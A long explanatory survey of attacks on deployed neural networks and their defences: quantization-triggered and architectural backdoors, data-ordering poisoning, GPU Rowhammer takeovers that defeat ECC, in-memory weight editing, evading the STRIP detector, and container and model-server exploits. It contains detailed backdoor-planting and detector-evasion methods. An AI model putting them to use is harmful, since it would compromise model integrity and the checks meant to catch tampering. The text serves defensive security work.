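This attack needs no access to the user's computer, because the user compresses the downloaded model, often by changing a single setting. But the attacker has to predict which compression method the user will choose. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outsiders, who can only target common default settings, from insiders at a supplier or in the company itself, who know which method the company will use. An unusual method might therefore give some protection against outsiders.

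The obvious precaution for our company is to test the compressed model that its customers will use. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task. The defender runs the same adapter with the full-precision model and with the exact compressed version, then checks whether compression causes new mistakes on questions with known answers. This should work well when compression alone activates the bad behaviour. If the attack also requires a secret word in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues' did, the test questions would have to include that word.

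A defender can also try to repair the weights. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), two attacks succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on a standard image dataset without a defence. Earlier defences suppressed one attack but were inconsistent against the other, especially with 4-bit weights. The paper's own correction to the weights worked on both image classifiers and language models.

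### Backdoors in the network's design

Developers also copy the code that defines a network's structure, even when they plan to train all the weights themselves. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in this code. They added a connection that carries the original image past most of the trained layers to a detector made of fixed arithmetic. The detector's output is close to zero for most images, but a small checkerboard in the image, the trigger, makes it large enough to overwhelm the network's other calculations. Because the detector has no weights to train, the backdoor survived when a second developer discarded the attacker's weights and retrained the network on different data. In one retrained face classifier, the trigger made the network identify everyone as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen him in advance,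 because the result depended on weights that didn't exist yet.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any design with a direct path from input to output, and looking for unusual components. Later attacks are more capable. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that an architectural backdoor made by Langford and colleagues still worked 96.2 per cent of the time after complete retraining. A BadNets backdoor worked less than 2 per cent of the time after the same retraining. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that let one customer read or alter another's answers when a server processes their requests together. It also proposes a way to analyse the network's graph that can prove the requests stay separate.

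Human reviewers have done badly at finding these backdoors. In Langford and colleagues' study, only 37 per cent noticed the backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 people compared clean and backdoored code for two models. Eight preferred the backdoored code for the first model, and ten preferred it for the second. After the researchers warned them that there might be a backdoor, one person found the one in the first model and nobody found the one in the second. The study was small, but a company should not rely on code review alone.

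Automatic scanners have flagged suspicious structures in public models on Hugging Face. However, Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger one, so the flags may be false alarms.

### Backdoors in the order of the data

The data-ordering attack mentioned in the first section takes place earlier still, between the dataset and the training program. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used the fact that each training step depends only on the combined gradient of a batch. Their attacker works out the gradient that a poisoned batch X̂ would produce, then searches for a batch X of genuine examples that has nearly the same effect:

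minimise ‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖², with every example in X taken from the real dataset,

where L is the cost that training reduces. The attacker feeds X to the model, which learns much the same thing as it would from the poison. Simply shuffling the data can ruin a model's accuracy, but planting a backdoor this way also involves choosing which genuine examples to repeat and which to leave out.

The results depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern covering the whole image, the attack success rate averaged up to 91 per cent for a white-box attacker and 68 per cent for a black-box attacker, compared with more than 99 per cent for ordinary poisoned images. With a pattern of white lines, the figures were at most 34 and 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. ImpNet is much more reliable but requires control of a compiler, while this attack only requires control of something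 that delivers data during training, such as the sampling code, the storage system or the operating system.

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers record the source of the random choices that determine each batch. That record should also include the examples that actually reached the model, because an attacker who has compromised the disk or the operating system may have replaced the random batch that the sampling code requested.

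## Flipping bits in a graphics card's memory

Most of the attacks so far change a file or a program before the model runs. A company could check all its files and still serve a damaged model, because the computer copies the weights into the graphics card's memory before using them, and they can change there too. Since July 2025, researchers have shown that a program with no special permissions can alter other data on a card just by reading its own data very fast.

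### How reading memory can change it

A graphics card's memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and the memory chip has to activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Because charge leaks away, the chip also refreshes every row by reading it and restoring its charges. GDDR6, the type of memory in many workstation cards, refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

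Activating a row makes the cells in the rows beside it lose charge slightly faster. If a program activates the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The next refresh then writes back the wrong value. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer and have studied it in the main memory of ordinary computers since 2014. It has become easier to produce in newer, denser memory. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power version of DDR4.

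One flipped bit can matter a great deal. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit floating-point format, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number m. The weight is

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of the five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Weights are usually smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it nearly always makes the weight 65,536 times as large. The neuron that uses this weight can then dominate its layer's output. Flipping the last fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would have no noticeable effect.

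### GPUHammer and Nvidia's answer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. This is a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also rent it out. Graphics memory had seemed a difficult target because reading it takes about four times as long as reading a computer's main memory, it refreshes its rows more often, and Nvidia does not publish which addresses lie in which rows. Lin and colleagues worked out enough of the layout by timing pairs of reads. They then ran many threads in parallel to approach the maximum of about 500,000 activations in one refresh period, five times what a single thread could reach.

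Lin and colleagues also had to get past target row refresh, a defence built into the memory chips. The chip keeps track of rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only about 16 rows. The team hammered up to 24 rows in turn, most of them decoys, so the chip often lost track of the row that mattered. Spreading 500,000 activations over 24 rows left only about 21,000 for each, and even the weakest cells needed about 12,000 to flip. The team hammered four of the card's 384 banks, which are separate blocks of rows, and found eight flips.

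An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, so the attacker's program first tests its own memory to find them. It then releases that memory in a way that causes the victim's weights to be stored there. The attacker and the victim must share a card, as they do when a cloud company has several customers take turns on one.

Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers to below 1 per cent by flipping a single top exponent bit in each. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The model's owner would soon notice the drop and could repair the model by reloading the weights. But checking the checkpoint's hash would not reveal the cause, because the file on the disk has not changed.

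Nvidia recommended switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the card reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A single flipped bit changes the check bits of exactly the groups it belongs to. This combination identifies the bit, so the card can flip it back. Two flipped bits produce a combination that matches no single bit, so the card detects an error but can't tell which bits flipped.

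This was good advice at the time, because all eight were single-bit flips, which ECC could correct. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes Nvidia's notice of July 2025, which cites the researchers' finding that ECC stopped the attack. On an A6000, ECC slows models by up to 10 per cent and uses 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes. Cards with GDDR6 come with ECC switched off.

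### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

By April 2026, three teams had found that a graphics card's page table is a more valuable target than the weights. Programs on the card use virtual addresses, and the page table lists which physical block of memory, or page, each address refers to. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, manages this table so that each program can reach only its own pages.

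In these attacks, the attacker hammers the rows next to part of the page table. A flipped bit makes one entry point to a different page, which the attacker has arranged to contain more of the table. The attacker's program can then edit its own entries to gain access to all of the card's memory. Each entry also has a field that specifies whether the page is on the card or in the computer's main memory. By changing this field, the attacker can read and write main memory, including the parts that belong to the operating system.

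In GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues increased the number of flips by hammering the rows on both sides of the target. Consecutive addresses in GDDR6 are not always physical neighbours, so they first found those rows by hammering nearby rows one at a time and recording which ones caused a known weak cell to flip. They also hammered several banks at once. They averaged 129 flips per bank, compared with two for GPUHammer. They tested 25 cards, and nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so GPUHammer's result was not peculiar to its one card.

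GeForge, another of the three attacks, did much the same as GDDRHammer. Both needed the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) to be off. This hardware controls which parts of main memory each device can access, so it can stop a graphics card from reading the operating system's data even after the attacker has rewritten the card's page table. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the IOMMU is off by default.

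Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) also got past the IOMMU in *GPUBreach*. The card needs access to some of main memory, including the driver's buffers. As The Hacker News (2026) explained in April, the attacker uses the card to corrupt data in these buffers. The driver trusts this data, and bugs in the driver then let the attacker write anywhere in the operating system's core and open a command line with root access. The IOMMU works as designed throughout. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that the driver bugs were newly discovered. Nvidia can fix bugs of this kind but not the memory in cards it has already sold.

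The attack also extracted secret keys from Nvidia's library for quantum-resistant encryption. A company that shares a graphics card could therefore have its keys stolen as well as its model's accuracy damaged.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

ECC would still have stopped all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker could produce enough bit flips to overwhelm ECC.

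Earlier attacks on graphics cards activated the decoy rows about as often as the target row, which wasted most of the activations. Attackers of ordinary memory had solved this problem years before by hammering the target rows much harder than the decoys. This was difficult on graphics cards because they merge repeated reads of a row from the same group of threads, so a program that reads a row several times may activate it only once. Lin and colleagues found that reads from different groups to different parts of the row stayed separate. They also inferred that target row refresh acts only about once in every 72 ordinary refresh commands; earlier attackers had assumed it acted at every one. They could therefore hammer the target row intensively for longer before switching to decoys.

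Their pattern gives the target up to 110,000 activations per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as GPUHammer's. On the cards they tested, the most sensitive cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. GPUHammer's pattern reached only about 17,000, so it could flip very few cells. The new pattern also flips many less sensitive cells, which is why 6.6 times as many activations can produce thousands of times as many flips.

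With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found about 72,800 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A4000, 75,000 on an A4500, 114,500 on an A6000 and 377,600 on an A5000. The best attacks on DDR4 memory have reached about 550,000. When the team ran the new attack and GPUHammer on the same cards, the new one produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many compares the new attack on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000.

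The extra flips make a takeover much faster. A flip is useful only if it hits one of 25 particular bits in a page-table entry, and finding such a flip used to take most of the attacker's time. On the A6000, the whole attack took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's pattern but 1.1 minutes with the new one. On the A5000, the time fell from 6.9 minutes to about 36 seconds.

More flips also mean that two or three sometimes fall close together. Lin and colleagues concluded that Nvidia's ECC protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. With ECC off, they found 387 cases of two flips in the same block and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

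They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards did not let customers enable it. In four banks of the A6000, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it did not recognise. Three flipped bits can change the same check bits as a single flip elsewhere. The card then flips a bit that was right, reports a successful correction and continues with four wrong bits.

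#### Taking over a card with ECC on

To exploit these errors, an attacker has to know in advance where they will occur. Lin and colleagues took about four days to locate suitable bits on the A6000 without setting off the uncorrectable errors. The attack then took less than two minutes. Of the 94 double-flip errors, 26 were in useful positions, and so was the triple flip.

When a double flip corrupts the page table, the card detects the error, but programs already running on it continue for about 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to change the host's memory and gain root access, which persisted after the card's programs stopped. They demonstrated this with the IOMMU off, because the method from GPUBreach is hard to fit into that time.

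The card treats the triple flip as an ordinary corrected error, which removed the time limit. The flip gave Lin and colleagues root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They found one such flip, but had hammered only about a hundredth of the card's memory. The rest probably contains others, though one case is too few to estimate how many.

The table compares the five attacks. The numbers of flips are those in the GPUThor paper, all with ECC off.

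| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the attacker gained | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | Off | Irrelevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all of the host's memory | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root access to the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access to the host | On | Off for double flips, on for the triple flip |

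GeForge and GPUBreach used only slightly more bit flips than GPUHammer but took over the host, mainly because they chose a better target. Having many more flips available mattered for speed and for defeating ECC.

ECC is still worth having. On the A6000, it lengthened the attacker's preparation from about a minute to about four days, and the card counts corrected errors while the attacker searches for weak bits.

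#### Putting a card out of action

An attacker who only wants to stop the service has an easier job. On these cards, each uncorrectable error ends every running program, and nobody can use the card until it is reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. If a cloud machine takes 18 minutes to recover each time, the service is down for about 5.5 hours a day.

After an uncorrectable error, the card also replaces the affected row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, so the ninth error in a bank sets a flag that marks the card as eligible for replacement. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free new card from Nvidia.

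### Which cards are at risk

News reports disagree about what GPUThor achieved. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, and that the 387 double flips and two triple flips also occurred with ECC on. The paper reports root access with ECC on for the A6000 only, and those flip counts come from tests with ECC off. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, understates the attack by saying that the researchers could not demonstrate running arbitrary code, although the paper describes root access to the host. The Hacker News reports an uncorrectable error every two hours, based on 11 errors in one bank, whereas the paper gives an average of about one an hour over four banks.

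Server cards such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. Nobody has yet flipped bits in HBM with a program running on the card. The GPUThor team found no flips on an A30, the only HBM card it tested, and the GPUHammer team found none on an A100. But HBM is not immune. Lin and colleagues mention laboratory tests in which researchers used special equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations.

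Some coverage suggests that an A100 could be taken over too, based on an argument in the GPUThor paper rather than an experiment. The A100's ECC has the same basic limits, so a triple flip could get past it, but no one has shown how to cause one on that card. The H100 and the RTX 5090 also have error correction inside the memory chips, which would probably hide single flips but might not stop several at once.

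GPUThor found no flips on several newer cards with GDDR6, or on an RTX 4090, which uses the related GDDR6X. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier tests on cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 also produced none. I don't find this very reassuring, because GPUThor's researchers designed their pattern around the row refresh in one generation of cards, and other cards may need a different pattern. The A6000 also seemed highly resistant when GPUHammer had found only eight flips on it.

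The Next Web reported that the team would release the GPUThor code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where it would present the paper. The press does not seem to have reported what followed, or any criminal use of the code. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach was already public, so attackers could start experimenting before November.

### Backdoors from faults and malicious circuits

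An attacker can also use bit flips to plant a backdoor. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack, Targeted Bit Trojan, which flips bits in the weights that contribute to one chosen answer. The attacker then calculates a trigger to match the altered weights. OneFlip (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needs only one flipped bit. Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy would expose either change.

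Breier and colleagues' own attack would pass this comparison because it happens during training, before there is a trusted copy. Whenever the network trains on examples from one chosen class, the attacker disturbs the computation in certain neurons, and the network learns to associate the disturbed values with that class. After training, the attacker solves equations to construct images that produce similar values without any disturbance, and the network assigns them to the chosen class. In tests on handwritten digits, this worked for 60 to 100 per cent of the constructed images, with as few as 25 neurons attacked, and the network still classified ordinary digits accurately. The constructed images look like unrelated pictures with some noise, so a person would see that they were not digits. The attacker also has to observe the training data and time each fault to match it, whether the fault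 is caused by Rowhammer, a change in voltage or a laser. Poisoning the data would usually be much easier, but this attack, like the data-ordering one, leaves every training example genuine.

Someone who helps to design or manufacture a chip could build the backdoor into the accelerator. This kind of backdoor, called a hardware trojan, is an extra circuit that does nothing until a particular pattern of data, the trigger, passes through the chip, and then changes the result. Like ImpNet's extra branch, the circuit would survive retraining, but unlike ImpNet it would leave the compiled program clean. Comparing the answers from two manufacturers' chips would reveal the trojan only if an input contained the trigger, and few customers could take a chip apart and check it against its design. The attacker needs access to the design or the factory, which rules out most criminals but perhaps not a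 government.

### Protecting a card

Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a consortium through which research institutions share computing power, relayed it to its members. Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and ECC alone no longer counts as a complete defence. It also advises customers to choose data-centre cards where security matters most, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. Updating the driver does not fully solve the problem. The researchers advise against sharing a card between customers at all and recommend restricting untrusted programs.

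The Next Web points out that many cloud companies make their money by selling time on shared cards, so giving each customer a separate card would raise prices. ECC slows the card and takes up some of its memory, as described above, and some cards don't offer it.

Monitoring takes fewer resources but is imperfect. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good sign of an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. Replaced rows are another sign, but a triple flip that registers as a single one doesn't trigger a replacement.

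Our company should first find out who can run programs on its cards. A customer who only types questions can't normally hammer the memory, but another tenant on the same card can. So can a malicious software package or code hidden in an unsafe checkpoint, and paying for a separate card would not stop either of these.

A lasting solution requires new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction that handles several flips at once, or memory that counts the activations of every row and refreshes the neighbours before their bits flip. Stronger correction would take up more memory and slow the card further. Giving every row its own counter avoids the main weakness of target row refresh, where decoys can push a row off the list.

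Until then, the company can regularly compare the weights on the card with the checkpoint and reload them if they differ. This would catch weights altered by GPUHammer or OneFlip. It gives little protection against the page-table attacks, because an attacker with root access can falsify the comparison.

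## Changing a model through the operating system

An attacker can get root access to a machine through a Rowhammer attack on its graphics card, or just by stealing a password. Root access lets the attacker control what every program reads from the disk and keeps in memory, so they can change a model while it is running without changing its file.

### Editing weights in memory

Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors this way. They assume an attacker who can run programs on the victim's machine as root, or as an administrator on Windows, and who already knows the model's structure and weights. An attacker could realistically learn these for a product like a car by buying one and extracting the weights at home. They are harder to get if the model exists only on a company's server, though someone with root access there could copy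 the weights first and return later to plant the backdoor.

Operating systems let privileged users read and write another program's memory. The attacker's program searches that memory for a known sequence of weights and overwrites some of them.

The attacker works out the new values beforehand on another computer. Retraining the whole model on poisoned data would be simplest, but the largest model in the study takes up 184 megabytes, and sending that much data might set off an intrusion alarm. Costales and colleagues therefore changed as few weights as they could, with a method called masked retraining:

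1. Add poisoned copies of some training examples to the originals, as in BadNets.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the cost on this mixed set for every weight. A large gradient means that changing the weight would help the model learn the backdoor.
3. In each chosen layer, select the k weights with the largest gradients. Alternatively, select the block of k neighbouring weights with the largest total, which the attacker can overwrite in one go.
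4. Retrain the model, but let only the selected weights change.

If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the changes to them, each training step is

Δθ(new) = Δθ(old) − α m ∇C(θ + Δθ(old)),

where m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other.

The largest model was an image classifier with 45.9 million weights. Changing 250 weights in each of four layers, or 0.002 per cent of the total, gave an attack success rate of 92.8 per cent. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 95.0 to 92.2 per cent. Changing blocks of neighbouring weights was slightly less effective, and choosing the blocks at random gave a success rate of 82.5 per cent. The 1,000 new values fill about four kilobytes, which is easy to hide in ordinary network traffic.

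In a detector of malicious PDF files, changing a single block of ten weights raised the share of files with the trigger that got the attacker's answer from 54 to 93.0 per cent, and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. Changing blocks of ten weights in every layer of a network that steers a car had a success rate of 99.7 per cent. This figure overstates the attack's effect, because Costales and colleagues accepted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the attacker's, and the unaltered network already met that standard a third of the time. Blocks of ten were too small for a classifier of handwritten digits, where the trigger worked only 24 per cent of the time.

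The inspections described in earlier sections would find nothing. The poisoned examples exist only on the attacker's computer, so the company's training data is clean. The checkpoint still matches its hash because the attacker changed only the copy in memory. Restarting the program would reload the original weights, which would remove the backdoor but also the evidence of it.

A company could make the memory read-only once the weights are loaded. Costales and colleagues consider this a partial defence. The program has to write the weights to memory first, so an attacker can change them just before the memory becomes read-only. An attacker who can run code inside the program can also make the memory writable again.

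Anyone with root access could also alter the serving program to return a chosen answer, which is much easier than altering the weights. Costales and colleagues argue that weights are a better hiding place, because investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does but may never discover what a thousand altered weights are for.

### Defeating a run-time detector

Some detectors examine each input as it arrives, so it doesn't matter when the attacker planted the backdoor. One, STRIP, blends every input with random training images and measures how much the model's answers vary. The answers normally vary widely, but a trigger tends to survive the blending and produce the same answer each time, so unusually low variation, measured as entropy, is a warning sign.

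Costales and colleagues defeated STRIP by adding two penalties to the cost during retraining:

cost = ordinary cost + λ₁(μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ + λ₂(v − v₀)²/v₀.

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the entropy on blended inputs, μ₀ and v₀ are their values before the attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The retrained model learned the backdoor while keeping its entropy normal. Inputs with and without the trigger had almost identical entropy, so no threshold could separate them. The attack success rate and clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.97 to 95.2 per cent and from 99.1 to 97.4 per cent respectively. However, this test used only handwritten digits.

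### A backdoor made in advance

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) removed the need to know the victim model's weights. Their attacker knows only the model's structure, which is often public because many developers use the same few designs.

The attacker trains a narrow network, usually one channel wide, to output a large number such as 20 when the trigger is present and roughly zero when it isn't. The attacker then overwrites a strip of the victim's network with this small one, cuts the strip's connections to neighbouring neurons, and connects its output to the attacker's chosen answer. A large network has spare capacity, so losing the strip barely affects its performance. The same weights work on any model with the same structure as the victim's, and an ordinary computer virus could deliver them.

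The median attack success rate was above 99 per cent for every design tested. The loss of clean accuracy varied far more. It was 0.24 percentage points for a wide network on a simple set of images, but 13.56 points for a compact network designed for phones on a harder set. In the worst run with the compact network, accuracy fell from 72 to 39 per cent, a drop that any owner would notice.

The simplest way to change the model is to overwrite its file, but checking the file's hash would reveal the change. Qi and colleagues therefore also intercepted the operating system's file-reading functions, on both Windows and Linux. When a program reads the model file, it receives altered weights, while the file on the disk stays the same.

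Two well-known defences failed against this backdoor. One tries to reconstruct the trigger, and the other removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. STRIP did better. It caught 89 per cent of images when the trigger was a fixed patch, but only at a setting that also rejected 10 per cent of clean images. It caught far fewer images with more complicated triggers. Unlike Costales and colleagues, Qi and colleagues had not trained their backdoor to evade STRIP.

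Both teams attacked their own machines, so they showed what an attacker can do after getting in, not how often anyone could get in unnoticed. Neither team attacked a language model. Costales and colleagues edited the computer's main memory, but a model running on a graphics card uses the card's own copy of the weights, which an attacker would probably have to reach through the driver. Qi and colleagues' backdoor was also less reliable with triggers in the physical world, working in 75 per cent of 28 photographs that contained a printed or displayed trigger.

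### Escaping from a container

A likely way for an attacker to get root access on a cloud machine is to rent space on it and break out of the container their program runs in. Cloud companies often run AI programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits what the program can see, so several customers can use one machine. Unlike virtual machines, which each have their own operating system, containers share the host's, and a bug in anything they share may let a program escape.

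A container that uses a graphics card needs the host's driver, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects the container to that driver at startup. The toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while handling files that a customer supplied, which led to serious flaws in both 2024 and 2025.

Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* describes the 2024 flaw as a gap between checking a file and using it. An attacker who switches the file in that gap can gain access to the host's file system. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that Nvidia's September 2024 fix was incomplete, so companies that had installed it were still exposed. Versions up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable with their default settings, and version 1.17.4 was vulnerable if the user switched on an optional feature. With access to the host's file system, an attacker could reach the software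 that manages containers and give it commands as root.

The 2025 flaw, which the security company Wiz discovered, was simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's set-up programs ran on the host but accepted settings from the container's image, the file from which a container starts. One of those settings can make a program load additional code, so a malicious image could run its author's code on the host as root, then steal or alter the models of every other customer there. Nvidia fixed the flaw in July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it, and customers who couldn't update could switch off the affected step. The attack could work even on a host that can't be reached from the internet, if an engineer ran a malicious image there.

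On 6 December 2026, South Korea's NHN Cloud disclosed that attackers had broken in through a vulnerable Nvidia graphics driver (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*). *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that they breached containers and a hypervisor, the layer that separates virtual machines, and installed malware. Some customers' machines on that hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

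NHN Cloud did not name the flaws. Nvidia had announced 98 flaws in its drivers on 30 September, 63 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Nobody has publicly linked any of them to the attack, and the reports don't mention altered models. The break-in is evidence that attackers can get the access that Costales and colleagues assumed, but not that they use it to edit weights.

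### Breaking in through the model server

If the program serving the model has a bug, an attacker may not need to escape from a container. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in vLLM that let a stranger run code on the server by sending a malicious video.

The attack combined two bugs. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that the first bug made vLLM's error message for an invalid image reveal one of these addresses. This cut the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The second bug, in software that decodes compressed images, let the attacker write beyond the end of a block of memory and take control of the program.

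Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks at the time, but Red Hat rated the flaw critical in *CVE-2026-22778* and listed three of its own AI products as affected. An attacker who exploits it is inside the program that loads the weights, so they may not need root access to change them.

Attackers can sometimes change a model's behaviour without taking over the server. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers exploited a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running models. They used DNS rebinding, which lets a web page send requests to a private address through a visitor's browser. Their change to the model's behaviour persisted, unlike an edit in memory.

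### Model files that run code

An attacker can also get into a system through a malicious model file. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building networks, traditionally saves checkpoints with a Python module called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call functions, which helps programmers save complicated objects but also lets a malicious file run any command its author chooses.

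Hugging Face scans uploaded files for suspicious calls. This catches careless attackers, but a scanner has to recognise every dangerous call and interpret each file exactly as the program that later opens it will. Damaged files, for example, can be hard to scan properly. But a computer runs pickle instructions in order as it reads the file, so malicious instructions placed before the damaged part can still run.

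Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, removes the need to decide which instructions in a model file are safe, because the file has no instructions to run. It holds a short description of each table of weights, such as its name and size, followed by the numbers, which the program opening the file copies into memory. The format doesn't prevent backdoors, though, because the weights that Qi and colleagues wrote would be valid in a safetensors file.

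Some models also come with separate Python code, usually because their design is new and the serving software doesn't support it yet. Users of vLLM can refuse to run this code, but several flaws in 2026 got around vLLM's protections:

- Versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 could run code from a model's repository without checking whether the user had allowed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* notes that this happened as the server started, before it had received any requests.
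- For two families of models, vLLM always allowed the code, even if the user had explicitly refused it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*.
- One security check disappeared when Python ran in its optimised mode, which skips a type of test that programmers normally use for finding bugs. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

Our company should therefore require safetensors and reject models that need their own code, unless somebody has read that code. It should still open new models on an isolated machine first, because the settings meant to block the code may not work.

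### Checking the weights after loading

A hash of the file misses changes in memory, so the company would have to check the weights that the model is using. It could record a hash of them just after a trusted start and recalculate it at intervals. The hash has to cover the weights in their final form, because quantisation and compilation may have changed them since the company saved the checkpoint.

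Checking a random sample of a large model's weights is faster than reading every weight, but it is likely to miss an attack that changes only a few. If each check covers 1 per cent of the weights, the chance of missing every change is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) for 1,000 scattered changes, 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰) for ten, and 99 per cent for a single flipped bit. An attacker who can predict the schedule could also restore the original weights before each check.

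These checks assume the attacker can't interfere with the checking program. Someone with root access could make that program read a clean copy, just as Qi and colleagues made a program read an altered one. The check has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the hypervisor, and it needs a reliable way to read the memory on the graphics card.

### Separating customers

Wiz advises cloud companies to assume that a container has an undiscovered flaw and to add at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine. This advice still applied in September 2026, when The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported that code for escaping from containers was public while the newest version of Ubuntu, a common kind of Linux, still had no fix.

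Virtual machines are not a complete barrier either, as the compromised hypervisor at NHN Cloud shows. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a virtual machine read the host's memory on a live commercial service. Running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests, but reading memory alone could expose the weights.

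A separate physical machine for each customer avoids both problems but costs more. None of these barriers stops an attack that enters the company's own container through a malicious image or a bug in vLLM. They also depend on the cloud provider being honest. Banerjee and colleagues point out that whoever owns the platform may control its drivers and have physical access to its hardware.

### Confidential computing

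Confidential computing is meant for customers who don't want to trust the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system can't obtain, and blocks the host from altering that memory. Some recent graphics cards extend this protection to their own memory. An attacker with root access on the host would then be unable to find or overwrite the weights.

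The customer also needs to know that the protected machine started with the right software. The processor measures the software it loaded, essentially by hashing it, and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This is called attestation. The customer sends the model's decryption key only if the measurement matches the expected one. An altered serving program would produce a different measurement, so it would never receive the decryption key.

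This protection depends on the chip's manufacturer, the secrecy of its signing keys, and the hardware's resistance to tampering by anyone with physical access. The measurement usually describes the machine at startup, so it would not reveal a later edit by someone who got in through a bug in the model server. That attacker could also read the unencrypted weights. Attestation can't show that the approved weights are free of backdoors, and the host can still switch the machine off.

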